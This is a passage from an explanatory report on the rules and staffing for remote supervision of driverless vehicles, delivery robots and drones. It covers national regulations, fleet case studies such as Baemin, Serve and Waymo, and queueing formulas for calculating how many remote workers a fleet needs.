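Texas law relies much less on people. A 2017 law allows an automated vehicle to operate with no human on board and treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offenses. A 2025 law added a state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles. Its requirements include that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition and that first responders receive a plan for dealing with it. Neither law sets a ratio of vehicles to supervisors. A company could meet these rules with very few remote staff, though it would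 still need people to collect stranded trucks.

### Japan and China

Japan has had a permit system for Level 4 services since April 2023. The operator applies to the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who can be on board or at a remote site with video and sound from the vehicle. The supervisor monitors whether the system is working and arranges help after a crash, but isn't legally a driver. The law doesn't set how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee. At Eiheiji, the first service to receive a permit, one remote supervisor oversaw up to three slow electric carts on a fixed route.

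China is the usual example of a fixed ratio. The ratio comes from a trial guide that the national Ministry of Transport issued in late 2023, although people often describe it as a city rule. The guide lets fully automated taxis use remote safety officers instead of someone on board, if the city government agrees, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. The ratio is not a rule for delivery vans, because freight vehicles should, in principle, still have a safety officer on board.

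Chinese cities also make their own rules. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, the owner or manager of a fully automated vehicle must pay for the damage if the vehicle is at fault while it has no driver. The owner or manager can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the damage.

### Sidewalk robots and drones

Sidewalk delivery robots usually come under different laws from driverless vehicles. Virginia passed the first US state law on "personal delivery devices" in 2017, and Washington passed one in 2019. Both laws treat the company, or someone acting for it, as the operator who controls or monitors the robot. Both require at least $100,000 of liability insurance, and neither limits how many robots one person may oversee.

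The word "monitor" could mean watching every robot's camera feed, or having software that alerts someone when a robot gets stuck. The difference could easily change the number of staff a fleet needs by a factor of ten. Speed limits also vary widely. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots with an empty weight of up to 550 pounds (250 kg) to travel at 25 mph on roads, where they are more like small vans than pedestrians.

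Since April 2023, Japan has allowed remotely operated small vehicles on sidewalks if they are no more than 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, and go no faster than 6 km/h. They must follow the rules for pedestrians and have an emergency stop button. The company must notify the public safety commission in advance but doesn't need a permit.

South Korea puts more weight on testing the machine. Since November 2023, outdoor robots of up to 500 kg and 15 km/h have been allowed on sidewalks once they pass a safety certification, and their operators must have insurance. A certificate is good evidence that a robot can stop for a pedestrian, but weaker evidence that someone will come when it gets stuck at a crossing, because that depends on the operator.

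The clearest American limit on how many vehicles one person may oversee applies to drones. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's ordinary rules for small drones, known as Part 107, a certified remote pilot may operate only one aircraft at a time, though the agency can waive this limit. Large delivery services generally fly under air-carrier certificates and exemptions instead, so the number of drones per pilot depends on what the agency has approved for each company. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. These would put more responsibility on the company and make it easier for one person to oversee several aircraft.

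### The rules compared

In this table, "none fixed" means the rule does not set a number, although an authority may still consider staffing when it grants a permit.

| Rule | Who must be available | Main qualification | Vehicles per person | Who answers for harm or offenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Level 4 | Technical supervisor, at all times | Engineering qualification, maker's training, license | None fixed | Keeper without fault; supervisor if at fault |
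| Germany, remote driving | Remote driver, in Germany | Age 21, license for three years, training | 1 | Keeper without fault; remote driver as driver |
| Britain, user-in-charge | Person in the driving seat | License, fit to drive | 1 | User-in-charge protected until the takeover time ends |
| Britain, no user-in-charge | Licensed operator | Good repute, finances and competence; staff rules undecided | None fixed | Operator for its license duties; self-driving entity for the vehicle |
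| Japan, Level 4 (2023) | Supervisor, on board or remote | Able to carry out the duties | None fixed | Permit holder for running the service properly |
| China, driverless taxis (2023 guide) | Remote safety officer | Training for the role | 3 at most | In Shenzhen, owner or manager |
| California, driverless testing (2018) | Remote operator | License for the vehicle class | None fixed | Manufacturer receives police notices from July 2026 |
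| Texas (2017 and 2025) | No remote supervisor specified | None specified | None fixed | Owner of the driving system, for traffic offenses |
| Virginia, sidewalk robots (2017) | Company or agent who controls or monitors | None specified | None fixed | Company, with compulsory insurance |
| US, small drones (Part 107) | Remote pilot | Pilot certificate | 1, unless waived | Remote pilot |

The rules that limit each person to one vehicle mostly cover people who steer or fly it, or who must be ready to. Most of the other rules cover people who advise or respond, and of these, only China's specifies how many vehicles one person may oversee.

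### A fixed ratio or proof that supervision works

A ratio of one vehicle per person is easy to justify for remote driving, because nobody can safely steer two vans through traffic at once, however good the equipment is. The right ratio for remote assistance is much less obvious, because it depends on how often vehicles need help, how long each response takes and what happens while a vehicle waits.

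The main advantage of a fixed ratio is easy enforcement. An inspector can count the staff on duty and the vehicles in service without having to understand the software. A ratio also stops companies from competing by cutting staff before anyone knows how many people the work requires. For these reasons, China's figure made some sense in 2023, when regulators had little experience.

But a fixed ratio can soon be badly out of date. One person for every three vehicles would have meant up to 1,000 people on duty at Waymo in February 2026, instead of about 70. Most of them would have had little to do. They might have caught more errors by watching the cameras, but probably not many, given the vigilance decrement.

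A ratio also doesn't measure the quality of supervision. A company could comply with one badly trained assistant for every three vans, while another with one excellent assistant for every 20 might break the rule, even if its vans waited less and received fewer wrong answers.

The law could instead require the company to prove that its supervision works. The company might have to show how long vehicles wait for help in the busiest hour, how often assistants give wrong answers in realistic tests, and what happens when the network or the operations center fails. The number of people it needed would then depend on how often its vehicles needed help, which would give it a reason to improve them.

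*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German technology association Bitkom, similarly argues that the fixed 90-day inspection is disproportionate and a daily test drive isn't strictly necessary, because driverless vehicles constantly diagnose themselves. The argument is reasonable for faults that sensors detect reliably, but self-diagnosis can miss unanticipated faults, and Bitkom represents companies that would save money from the change. Both duties remained in the German ordinance after an amendment in May 2026.

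The biggest difficulty with requiring proof is that the company holds most of the evidence, as Markey found. A regulator who can't get figures on remote help would have to trust the company's own account of whether it has enough staff. So this approach needs legal powers to demand data, such as those in the British Act, and people who can interpret the data.

A regulator could combine the two by starting a new service at a low ratio and raising it as the company shows that waiting times and errors stay within set limits. This would work best if the limits covered the worst hours as well as the average, since many vehicles can need help at once during a storm or power cut. A small city with no technical staff might still reasonably prefer a fixed ratio, which it can check by counting.

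## How delivery robots, vans and drones are supervised today

Companies call a delivery robot "autonomous" whether an employee walks behind it, ready to stop it, or it travels alone and occasionally signals a remote worker for help. The first arrangement needs one person per robot, while the second may need one per 20. The SAE roles defined in J3016 help distinguish these arrangements, but the standard doesn't cover sidewalk robots or drones, so the table gives the nearest equivalent.

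| Arrangement | Nearest J3016 role | Who has to notice trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walks with the robot and can stop it | Driver supervising at Level 2, or a safety driver testing a Level 4 robot | The person |
| A remote worker steers the robot the whole way | Remote driver, Level 0 | The person |
| A remote worker watches one or a few self-driving robots and corrects them | Remote driver supervising at Level 2 | The person |
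| A remote worker takes over on request, and the robot relies on this to stay safe | Remote fallback-ready user, Level 3 | Mostly the robot |
| A remote worker answers requests from many robots, which can all stop safely alone | Remote assistant, Level 4 | The robot |

Suppose a rental scooter is lying across the sidewalk. An employee on foot can move it, and a remote driver can steer the robot around it. Someone who watches several robots has to spot the scooter on the right screen and judge whether the robot will stop. A remote assistant learns about the scooter only when the robot requests help. This last arrangement lets one person cover many robots because the robots detect problems themselves, so a buyer should test how reliably they do it.

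Early American services used several of these arrangements. Alliance of CEOs' *Serve Robotics' new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don't require human assist* describes followers who trailed robots for safety, and remote operators at companies such as Coco and Kiwibot who monitored deliveries and took over when a robot needed help. Serve Robotics, an Uber spin-off, announced in January 2022 that its robots would operate without either in certain mapped areas. It argued that a robot that relies on remote operators for safety needs a mobile network that never fails and operators who never make mistakes.

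Serve called this Level 4. Its announcement, published by RoboticsTomorrow as *Serve Robotics Becomes First Autonomous Vehicle Company*, justified the label by saying that the robots could operate "routinely without human intervention" and could rely on their onboard capabilities for safety. Only the second reason is close to SAE's test, because a robot that rarely needs help could still be dangerous if nobody answers when it does.

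### Baemin's robots in Seoul

Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform run by Woowa Brothers, has published more about its supervision than Serve or Coco. It began delivering groceries by robot on February 25, 2025, from a store in Seoul's Gangnam district. According to Asia Business Daily's *"B Mart Orders Delivered by Robots"... Baemin Launches Unmanned Robot Delivery Service*, four robots called Dilly carried up to 20 kg each at 1.5 meters per second, a fast walking pace. They delivered to the entrances of about 300 buildings with no staff walking alongside.

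Remote operators still did plenty of supervision, though. Each had to keep two or three robots on screen all the time, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026), a Korean trade report. That number had risen to more than ten by April 2026 and more than 20 by December. Most of the other figures below come from *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), and the launch hours come from Asia Business Daily.

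| | Launch, February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | More than 20 |
| Delivery radius | 1.5 km | About 2.5 km |
| Service hours | 7 hours a day, weekdays only | 14 hours a day |
| Distance driven autonomously each month | 56 km | More than 7,000 km |
| Robots per remote operator | 2 or 3 | More than 20 |
| Remote interventions per delivery | Starting level | About one-eighth of the starting level |
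| Share of distance without intervention | Not reported | 99.2 percent |

Woowa Brothers credits its monitoring system, which now assigns operators a specific task when a robot needs help, instead of requiring them to watch every robot. The robots have therefore gone from supervised to unsupervised. At launch, the operator's job resembled supervising at Level 2. Lee doesn't specify whether operators now advise the robots, which would resemble remote assistance, or steer them, which would resemble remote driving.

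A person in charge of 20 robots may have only a few moving at once. If 20 robots drive 7,000 km in a 30-day month, each covers about 11.7 km a day. At the launch speed of 1.5 meters per second, that takes a little over two of the 14 hours of daily service. On average, then, only about three of the 20 would be moving at any moment, or about six if crowds and traffic signals halve their speed. The rest are presumably waiting for an order, a customer or a battery charge. More will be moving at busy times, but the average workload is lighter than following 20 moving robots.

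The size of the fleet may also limit the ratio. Baemin has only a little over 20 robots in the area, so one operator can already cover all of them. It is not known whether the same person could cope with 40.

### Better driving or less watching?

Baemin's interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth while the number of robots per operator rose roughly eightfold, but the first change may explain little of the second, because each robot is also much busier. If the 56 km at launch covers a full month of weekdays, each robot drove about 0.1 km per hour of service then, compared with about 0.83 km now. Allowing for Lee's figure that the average distance per order grew by 17 percent, each robot now makes about seven times as many deliveries an hour. That almost cancels the fall in interventions per delivery, so an hour of service would produce nearly as many interventions per robot as before,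 and the higher ratio of robots to operators would have come almost entirely from operators no longer watching the robots.

However, the service started late in February, so the 56 km might cover only four working days. In that case, interventions per robot-hour fell to less than a fifth of their earlier rate, and better driving could explain much of the higher ratio, though the published figures are consistent with either explanation.

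The change in monitoring could have caused part of the fall in interventions. An operator who watches a robot approach a crowd may take over to be safe. Once operators act only on requests, these precautionary interventions stop, and the intervention rate drops even if the robot has not improved. Some of the precautionary interventions were probably unnecessary, but others may have prevented an accident. Finding out how many would require incident figures from before and after the change.

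Total interventions may also have grown, to about 13 times as many a month as at launch. Distance rose about 125-fold, which means about 107 times as many deliveries if each order also involves 17 percent more travel, and each delivery needed an eighth as many interventions. This estimate is rough, again because the starting month is uncertain.

Most of Baemin's experience is also recent. According to 변, its robots have driven a little over 40,000 km autonomously in total, which is less than six months' driving at the current rate. The company intends to bring deliveries to apartment doors in 2027 (Lim, 2026, *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*). At present customers do the last part of the delivery themselves by coming down to the ground floor. In an August interview (전, 2026, *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*), Kim Byung-oh, head of Woowa's robotics lab, said that robots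 can already use elevators and shared entrance doors, but that fitting the technology into real buildings is more difficult. The interview also mentions the cost to residents. Interventions could easily become more common for a while when robots start going indoors.

### What 99.2 percent can hide

If people are involved in 0.8 percent of the 7,000 km driven each month, they are involved in 56 km. Coincidentally, the robots drove the same distance autonomously in a month at launch.

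The 56 km could consist of a few long interventions or thousands of short ones. The table shows three possibilities, assuming the service runs 14 hours a day for 30 days.

| Average distance per intervention | Interventions a month | Interventions per hour of service | Distance between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5,600 | 13.3 | 1.25 km |
| 50 m | 1,120 | 2.7 | 6.25 km |
| 200 m | 280 | 0.7 | 25 km |

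All three cases give 99.2 percent. In the first, the operator gets a new task every four or five minutes, and a robot probably needs help on many of its trips. In the last, the operator spends most of the shift waiting. To decide how many operators to hire, a company needs to know which case it is in, and it can't work that out from the percentage.

Distance is also a poor measure of the operator's time, because the robot doesn't move while the operator opens the task, looks through the cameras and works out what has gone wrong. At 1.5 meters per second, steering a robot for 56 km takes a little over ten hours, or about 2.5 percent of the 420 hours of service in a month. Even at a quarter of that speed, steering takes only a tenth of those 420 hours.

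Some help involves no remote driving. If a robot stops at a crossing and requests help, an operator can confirm that the crossing is clear and the robot can drive itself across. A company might reasonably count that trip as autonomous. Waymo, which says it never drives its robotaxis remotely, could claim on this basis that 100 percent of its trips were autonomous, even though about 70 people were on duty to answer its vehicles' requests.

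The percentage also omits mistakes that nobody noticed. A robot that blocks a wheelchair user without requesting help still counts as driving without intervention. The percentage probably leaves out help from strangers too. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) cites a study of online videos that recorded seven pedestrians pushing a stuck delivery robot. These were interventions, but the company may have no record of them.

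The 0.8 percent that people handle is unlikely to be a random sample of the route. Rojas reports that interventions cluster at crosswalks, construction sites and sudden obstacles. A crosswalk is a small part of a trip but one of the few places where a car can hit the robot, so people could be managing much more than 0.8 percent of the risk.

According to the headline of Rojas's article, remote staff steer the Seoul robot through every crosswalk, but the article contains no evidence for this. Baemin's own figure also makes it unlikely, since it leaves 8 meters of human involvement per kilometer. That is barely enough to cross one two-lane street, and a robot in central Seoul must often cross more than that.

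Interventions per delivery is a better measure than the share of distance, because a short intervention counts as much as a long one. It is more useful still when reported with the average length of an intervention in minutes and with incident figures. Baemin has published the change in this measure but not the starting level, which makes the change hard to interpret. The same percentage fall would leave one intervention every two deliveries if the starting level were four per delivery, but one every 20 if it were 0.4.

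### Serve Robotics

Serve Robotics announced in December 2025 that it had deployed more than 2,000 robots, which it called the largest sidewalk delivery fleet in the United States. Its fleet is about a hundred times the size of Baemin's.

According to BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot*, an average of only 547 robots made deliveries each day in the last quarter of 2025. Many of the others were new, since Serve had deployed its 1,000th current-model robot only in October. Still, dividing 2,000 by the number of supervisors would have overstated how many robots each one supervised.

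*Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026), by Serve's head of safety, describes what the company's remote supervisors do. When a robot recognizes that it can't get through or can't proceed safely, it flags the problem and a supervisor gives "corrective guidance". When a robot detects an impact, it sends an alert with supporting information. The supervisor reviews the alert first and can pass it to an incident response team, which decides whether someone needs to collect the robot. The team then looks for the root cause before the robot returns to service.

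This resembles remote assistance, with a separate group for emergencies, as at Waymo. But Serve Robotics' undated web page *Our commitments to accessibility* describes trained operators in one place as "available to step in when needed" and in another as people who "continuously monitor the robots". Only continuous monitoring would make the robots supervised vehicles. The page also refers to robots moving "with operator support", which could include remote driving.

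The fleet's size makes it doubtful that people watch every robot closely. BTW Media reports that the robots were ready for work for a combined 6,676 hours a day in late 2025. One observer per robot would have required about 835 eight-hour shifts every day, for a business with revenue of $3.0 million in the following quarter. With ten robots per observer, Serve would still have needed more than 80 shifts a day. "Continuously" probably means that software checks the robots and people look at a summary, though Serve hasn't made this clear.

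BTW Media found neither Serve's supervision ratio nor its intervention rate in the public record it reviewed. It did find a completion rate of 99.8 percent, in a case study by the chipmaker Nvidia. This rate is not comparable to Baemin's 99.2 percent, because the two measure different things. Serve's rate counts a delivery as complete when the customer gets the order, even if a supervisor steered the robot all the way, so a fleet with no automation could reach 99.8 percent.

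In December 2026 Serve announced a new driving model, which replaces hand-written navigation rules with a single system that learned to drive from laser and camera data. According to Rojas, in its early rollout the model cut supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50 percent in difficult, crowded places. Rojas doesn't say whether the reduction is per kilometer, per delivery or per hour. If it is per kilometer, a robot that travels 50 percent faster needs help as often per hour of driving as before. Each supervisor could then handle more deliveries, but not necessarily more moving robots at once.

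Businesses can now order Serve's robots without going through Uber Eats or DoorDash. Newsroom America's *Tesla Opens Cybercab to Private Buyers as Robotics Startups Face Setbacks* (2026) reports that Serve still handles dispatch, navigation and remote supervision for these orders. A small delivery company could therefore use the robots without training any supervisors, but it would have no direct control over how many supervisors Serve has on duty at busy times. It would be sensible for the company to ask for a guaranteed response time.

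### Coco, Starship and DoorDash's Dot

Coco's remote staff also train the robots. In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* (2025), Zhou, the company's chief AI scientist, writes that teleoperators monitor the robots during deliveries and can "intervene or provide guidance" when a robot is uncertain. The same employee may therefore switch between remote driving and remote assistance within a shift. Zhou gives no supervision ratio.

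Coco is developing software that learns from each intervention, so that the robot can eventually handle a similar situation alone. This should reduce the number of requests for help. It also makes the quality of the operators' work more important, because the robot could learn their bad habits. If operators regularly squeeze past pedestrians to save time, the robot may start to do this on its own. The software learns only from interventions, so it can't learn from errors that nobody saw.

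Starship Technologies has more robots than Serve. It reportedly had more than 3,000 in about 300 places across eight countries in August 2026, and had completed 10 million deliveries. Its remote operators have traditionally been able to drive a robot remotely when it is in difficulty. Starship's scale is good evidence that sidewalk delivery can work commercially with remote support, but its delivery count, like Serve's completion rate, is little guide to how much support the robots receive.

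DoorDash's Dot, introduced in September 2025, is harder to supervise remotely because it can travel at 20 mph (32 km/h) and uses roads and bike lanes as well as sidewalks. If a remote worker takes five seconds to respond, a Baemin robot at its launch speed moves 7.5 meters, and Dot at full speed moves 45 meters. Stopping to wait for an answer is also a worse option in a traffic lane than on a wide sidewalk. Dot therefore has to handle more by itself than a slower robot, even if their remote staff have the same job title.

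### Vans and trucks

Nuro started with small driverless delivery vehicles that had no room for people, but in 2024 it turned to supplying its technology to other companies. Judging by the companies' replies to Senator Markey, its remote staff are remote assistants in SAE's terms. The vehicles they support may increasingly carry passengers. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) describes Lucid cars with Nuro's system that began testing without a safety driver in November, after almost a year of trials with one. Service to the public should follow in early 2027.

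A van maker can use the same sequence, with a safety driver first and remote assistance later, if the van has a seat. During the first stage, the company pays for a person in every vehicle, so the supervision ratio is one vehicle per person, or lower if remote staff are also on duty. Adding automation can therefore increase the number of people per vehicle before reducing it.

Gatik carries goods by truck between warehouses and stores on short, repeated routes. In 2021 it began running trucks with nobody at the wheel for Walmart, on a fixed seven-mile route in Bentonville, Arkansas. Engineers can study every junction on such a route in advance, and remote staff quickly learn where trucks tend to need help. A parcel van that visits different streets each day has neither advantage. The number of vehicles each remote worker can supervise on a fixed route is therefore likely to be too optimistic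 for home deliveries, even if the software is equally good.

The Chinese companies Neolix and Zelos make small cargo vans with no cab for a safety driver, so anyone supervising one has to work remotely or follow in another vehicle. Under China's national trial guide, freight vehicles should in principle have a safety officer aboard. That rule doesn't suit these vans, and cities have admitted them under local schemes for low-speed driverless vehicles. Beijing issued some of the first permits in 2021, with Neolix among the recipients. Each scheme can set its own conditions, so a supervision ratio from one Chinese city doesn't necessarily apply in another.

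These vans also carry far more than a sidewalk robot, so one stranded van can delay a whole neighborhood's parcels. An employee can't lift a van into the back of a car, so van fleets need people nearby who can drive or tow the vehicles. A ratio of vans to remote staff leaves these people out.

### Drones

Delivery drones have gone through much the same change as sidewalk robots. US regulators used to require visual observers, the drone equivalent of followers, who stood on the ground and watched the sky around the drone for other aircraft. In late 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration allowed the drone delivery companies Zipline and Wing to fly some deliveries without observers, relying on technology to keep clear of other aircraft.

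Software typically flies a delivery drone along its planned route, while a remote pilot oversees several flights and can tell a drone to wait, return or land. The pilot's role is closer to remote assistance than to remote driving, although the pilot has legal duties that a remote assistant lacks. Each company's approval sets its own limit on how many drones one pilot may oversee, and that limit can change, so a drone-to-pilot ratio for Zipline or Wing means little without its date and location.

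A drone can't stop and wait for long, because hovering drains the battery. It needs a safe response ready before it takes off, such as flying home or landing at a site chosen in advance. Having these responses ready may make some problems easier to supervise than they are on the ground. If a storm approaches, a pilot can recall every drone in the area with much the same instruction, while 20 robots stuck in the snow may each need a different solution.

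## How to calculate the number of supervisors a fleet needs

Baemin has one operator for more than 20 robots, and Waymo had one agent on duty for about 43 vehicles. Another company can't safely copy either ratio, but it can calculate its own once it has measured how often its vehicles need help, how long the help takes and how long a vehicle can wait.

### One worker's limit

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops too far. The usual estimate is:

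fan-out = (time a robot runs alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a delivery robot needs two minutes of help once an hour. It runs alone for the other 58 minutes, which gives the worker time to help 29 other robots for two minutes each. The fan-out is therefore 58 ÷ 2 + 1 = 30.

This works only if the robots request help one at a time. In practice, three may request help in the same minute and none in the next ten. The worker can't recover the idle minutes, and 30 robots leave no spare time to clear a backlog. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one person supervising several drones. When they included the time that drones spend waiting, the predicted capacity fell by up to 67 percent. A cut that large would lower the worker's limit from 30 robots to about ten.

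*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the largest useful team is always at least as big as the fan-out, however, so fan-out isn't a strict maximum. This is compatible with the drone result if the aim is to maximize the total work one person can supervise, because extra robots fill the person's idle time even though each robot waits longer. Longer waits may be acceptable for robots surveying a field, but they suit food delivery much less because the customer is waiting too.

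### A queue with several workers

Most fleets have several remote workers who share the requests, much as a call center does. The standard formula for this is Erlang C, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. It uses these symbols:

- N is the number of robots in service.
- r is the number of requests each robot makes per hour.
- s is the average time a worker spends on a request, in hours.
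- c is the number of workers on duty.
- a = N × r × s is the workload, expressed as the number of workers it would keep busy all the time.
- P is the share of requests that have to wait.
- W is the average wait over all requests, including those that a worker answers immediately.

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The formulas are:

X = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

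P = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X)

W = P × s ÷ (c − a)

They hold only if c is greater than a. Otherwise requests arrive faster than the workers can finish them, and the queue keeps growing.

If 100 robots each make one request an hour and a request takes two minutes on average, the workload is a = 100 × 1 × 2/60 = 3.33, so the fleet needs at least four workers. With five workers, X is 10.29 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 21.21, so the probability that a request has to wait is P = 10.29 ÷ 31.49, or about 33 percent. The average wait is W = 0.33 × 2 minutes ÷ 1.67, or about 24 seconds.

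| Workers on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests | Average wait, only those that wait | Requests that wait over a minute | Time each worker is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 118 s | 180 s | 47% | 83% |
| 5 | 33% | 24 s | 72 s | 14% | 67% |
| 6 | 15% | 7 s | 45 s | 4% | 56% |
| 7 | 6% | 2 s | 33 s | 1% | 48% |

With four workers, the number the fan-out formula gives as sufficient, two-thirds of requests have to wait. Adding a fifth worker cuts the average wait by about 80 percent, but adding a seventh shortens it by less than five seconds. The average can also mislead because it includes requests that are answered immediately. With five workers, the average wait is 24 seconds across all requests but 72 seconds among those that have to wait, which is a long time for a robot stopped halfway across a street.

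Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, that most take a short time and a few take much longer, and that any worker can answer any of them. Because the formula assumes a steady rate, a company should use figures from its busiest hour. An average over the whole day understates demand during the lunchtime rush.

The result is the number of supervisors who must be at their desks at any one time, so the operator has to employ more people than that. If each worker takes a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, as at May Mobility, keeping five desks occupied requires about 5.7 people on shift. For a service that runs 14 hours a day, seven days a week, this comes to about 555 paid hours a week, or 14 full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness.

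### Why large fleets need fewer workers per robot

With 1,000 robots, the workload is ten times as large, at 33.3. Ten separate centers with five workers each would need 50 people. A single center needs only 38 to keep the share of requests that have to wait at 33 percent, and the average wait falls to nine seconds. Lowering that share to 6 percent, as seven workers do for 100 robots, takes 44 people in a single center instead of 70 in ten separate ones.

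Pooling helps because a rush in one district often coincides with a quiet spell in another, so the spare capacity a center needs grows much more slowly than its workload. The smaller center has 1.7 more workers than its workload requires, while the larger one, with 38 people, has 4.7 more.

The same ratio of 20 robots per worker therefore gives very different service in fleets of different sizes:

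| Robots | Workers | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 5 | 33% | 24 seconds |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.5% | Under 0.1 seconds |

The figures for one worker are slightly too high, because in such a small fleet each waiting robot noticeably reduces the number of new requests. Still, a company with 40 vans would be unwise to copy Waymo's ratio of one assistant for every 43 vehicles and hire just one, because Waymo's assistants work in a pool of about 70. A small company could join a shared pool if the law allows it and the assistants know its vehicles.

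### The time it takes to understand a scene

The two minutes in the example have to include the time a worker needs to understand the robot's situation, which is easy to underestimate. A worker who switches to another robot doesn't know which way it was heading, what it has already tried or whether the person beside it is about to move.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, operators' loss of situational awareness was the main cause of waiting. Even in a highly automated arrangement, where operators stepped in only for exceptions and queues should have been short, the time they took to regain awareness reduced capacity by 36 percent.

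A small delay per request can lengthen the queue considerably. Suppose each request from the 100 robots takes 30 seconds longer because the worker first has to study the scene. The workload rises by a quarter, to 4.17. With five workers, the share of requests that wait rises from 33 to 62 percent, and the average wait rises from 24 to 112 seconds. Adding a sixth worker cuts the average wait to 27 seconds. Showing the last 20 seconds of video with each request might shorten the wait about as much as adding that worker, if it saved the same 30 seconds per request.

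More recent work also tries to model supervisors better. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model of fan-out that they found more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time. Research on remotely piloted air taxis treats radio calls as a queue and uses call times from simulations with four and with twelve aircraft per pilot, because pilots may take longer over each task, or rush it, when they have more aircraft. A delivery company should likewise measure s again whenever it raises its supervision ratio, since a figure measured with three robots per operator may not hold with 20.

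### When requests arrive together

The assumption most likely to fail is that requests arrive independently. Snow, a parade or a network fault can stop many vehicles at once.

Suppose 40 of the 100 robots meet the same problem in the same minute, and each request takes exactly two minutes. Five workers need eight rounds to clear the requests, so the average wait is seven minutes and the last five robots wait 14 minutes. With seven workers, the average wait is almost five minutes. The two extra workers therefore shorten the average wait in this emergency by only about a third, compared with more than 90 percent in ordinary operation.

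*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) analyzes requests that arrive in batches. It considers an unusual kind of remote help in which, when a vehicle detects likely trouble ahead, software simulates many ways the scene could develop and sends each one to a different person, so that the vehicle has a response ready for whichever one occurs. One vehicle therefore creates a batch of tasks. The mathematics also applies, at least roughly, when one event stops many vehicles.

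One study found that the number of staff needed grows in direct proportion to the size of the batches, but more slowly than the number of batches. In its example, all traffic in ten US metropolitan areas is automated, each task takes a minute on average, and all workers may be busy at once at most 0.1 percent of the time. Los Angeles has about 2.1 times the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times the staff. Doubling the batch size in either city would double the staff needed.

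The absolute numbers in the paper are weak evidence about today's fleets, because they rest on companies' 2018 reports of how often test vehicles needed a person. The pattern is more reliable, and one of Daw and colleagues' formulas gives a feel for it. If requests arrive in groups of n, the number in progress at any moment typically varies around its average, a, by about:

√(a × (n + 1) ÷ 2)

For the 1,000 robots, this is 5.8 when requests arrive singly and 13.5 when the same total number of requests arrives in groups of ten. With groups of ten, keeping the same safety margin would take about 58 workers instead of 44. This is an approximation and, according to the paper, works poorly when requests are rare. The paper also shows that counting a batch as separate requests always leads to too few staff.

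### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests led to a backlog and delayed answers, which added to the congestion.

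Waymo (2026) later reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that its vehicles detected the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 percent of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicle after the rest. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so fewer than 1,593 resulted from slow answers.

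The city's account is less favorable. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters had to move a Waymo vehicle at the substation that caused the power cut at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge. A stopped Waymo vehicle later delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and mostly waited on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge had slowed answers on the hotline as well as ordinary assistance.

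Erlang C can't predict waits when requests arrive faster than workers can finish them. In the example with 100 robots, five workers can finish 150 requests an hour. If a power cut doubled the requests to 200 an hour, the backlog would grow by 50 an hour. After half an hour, about 25 robots would be waiting, and a new request would wait ten minutes. The backlog would then grow more slowly, but only because stuck robots stop making new requests.

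Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, notes that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff may have had to free particular vehicles first. A queue that treats every request separately can send a worker to a vehicle that others are still blocking.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since a company can monitor its queue and withdraw vehicles before it overflows, but the software also contributed. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to its larger fleet.

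Its remedies mostly reduce the number of requests. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that vehicles there send fewer requests. This is probably cheaper than keeping enough assistants on duty for a rare disaster, although the vehicles then have to handle more intersections without help. Suspending the service earlier would also have helped, but perhaps not immediately. Most of the incident reports the city collected came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, when many vehicles still had to park or return to a depot.

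### Choosing which robot gets help first

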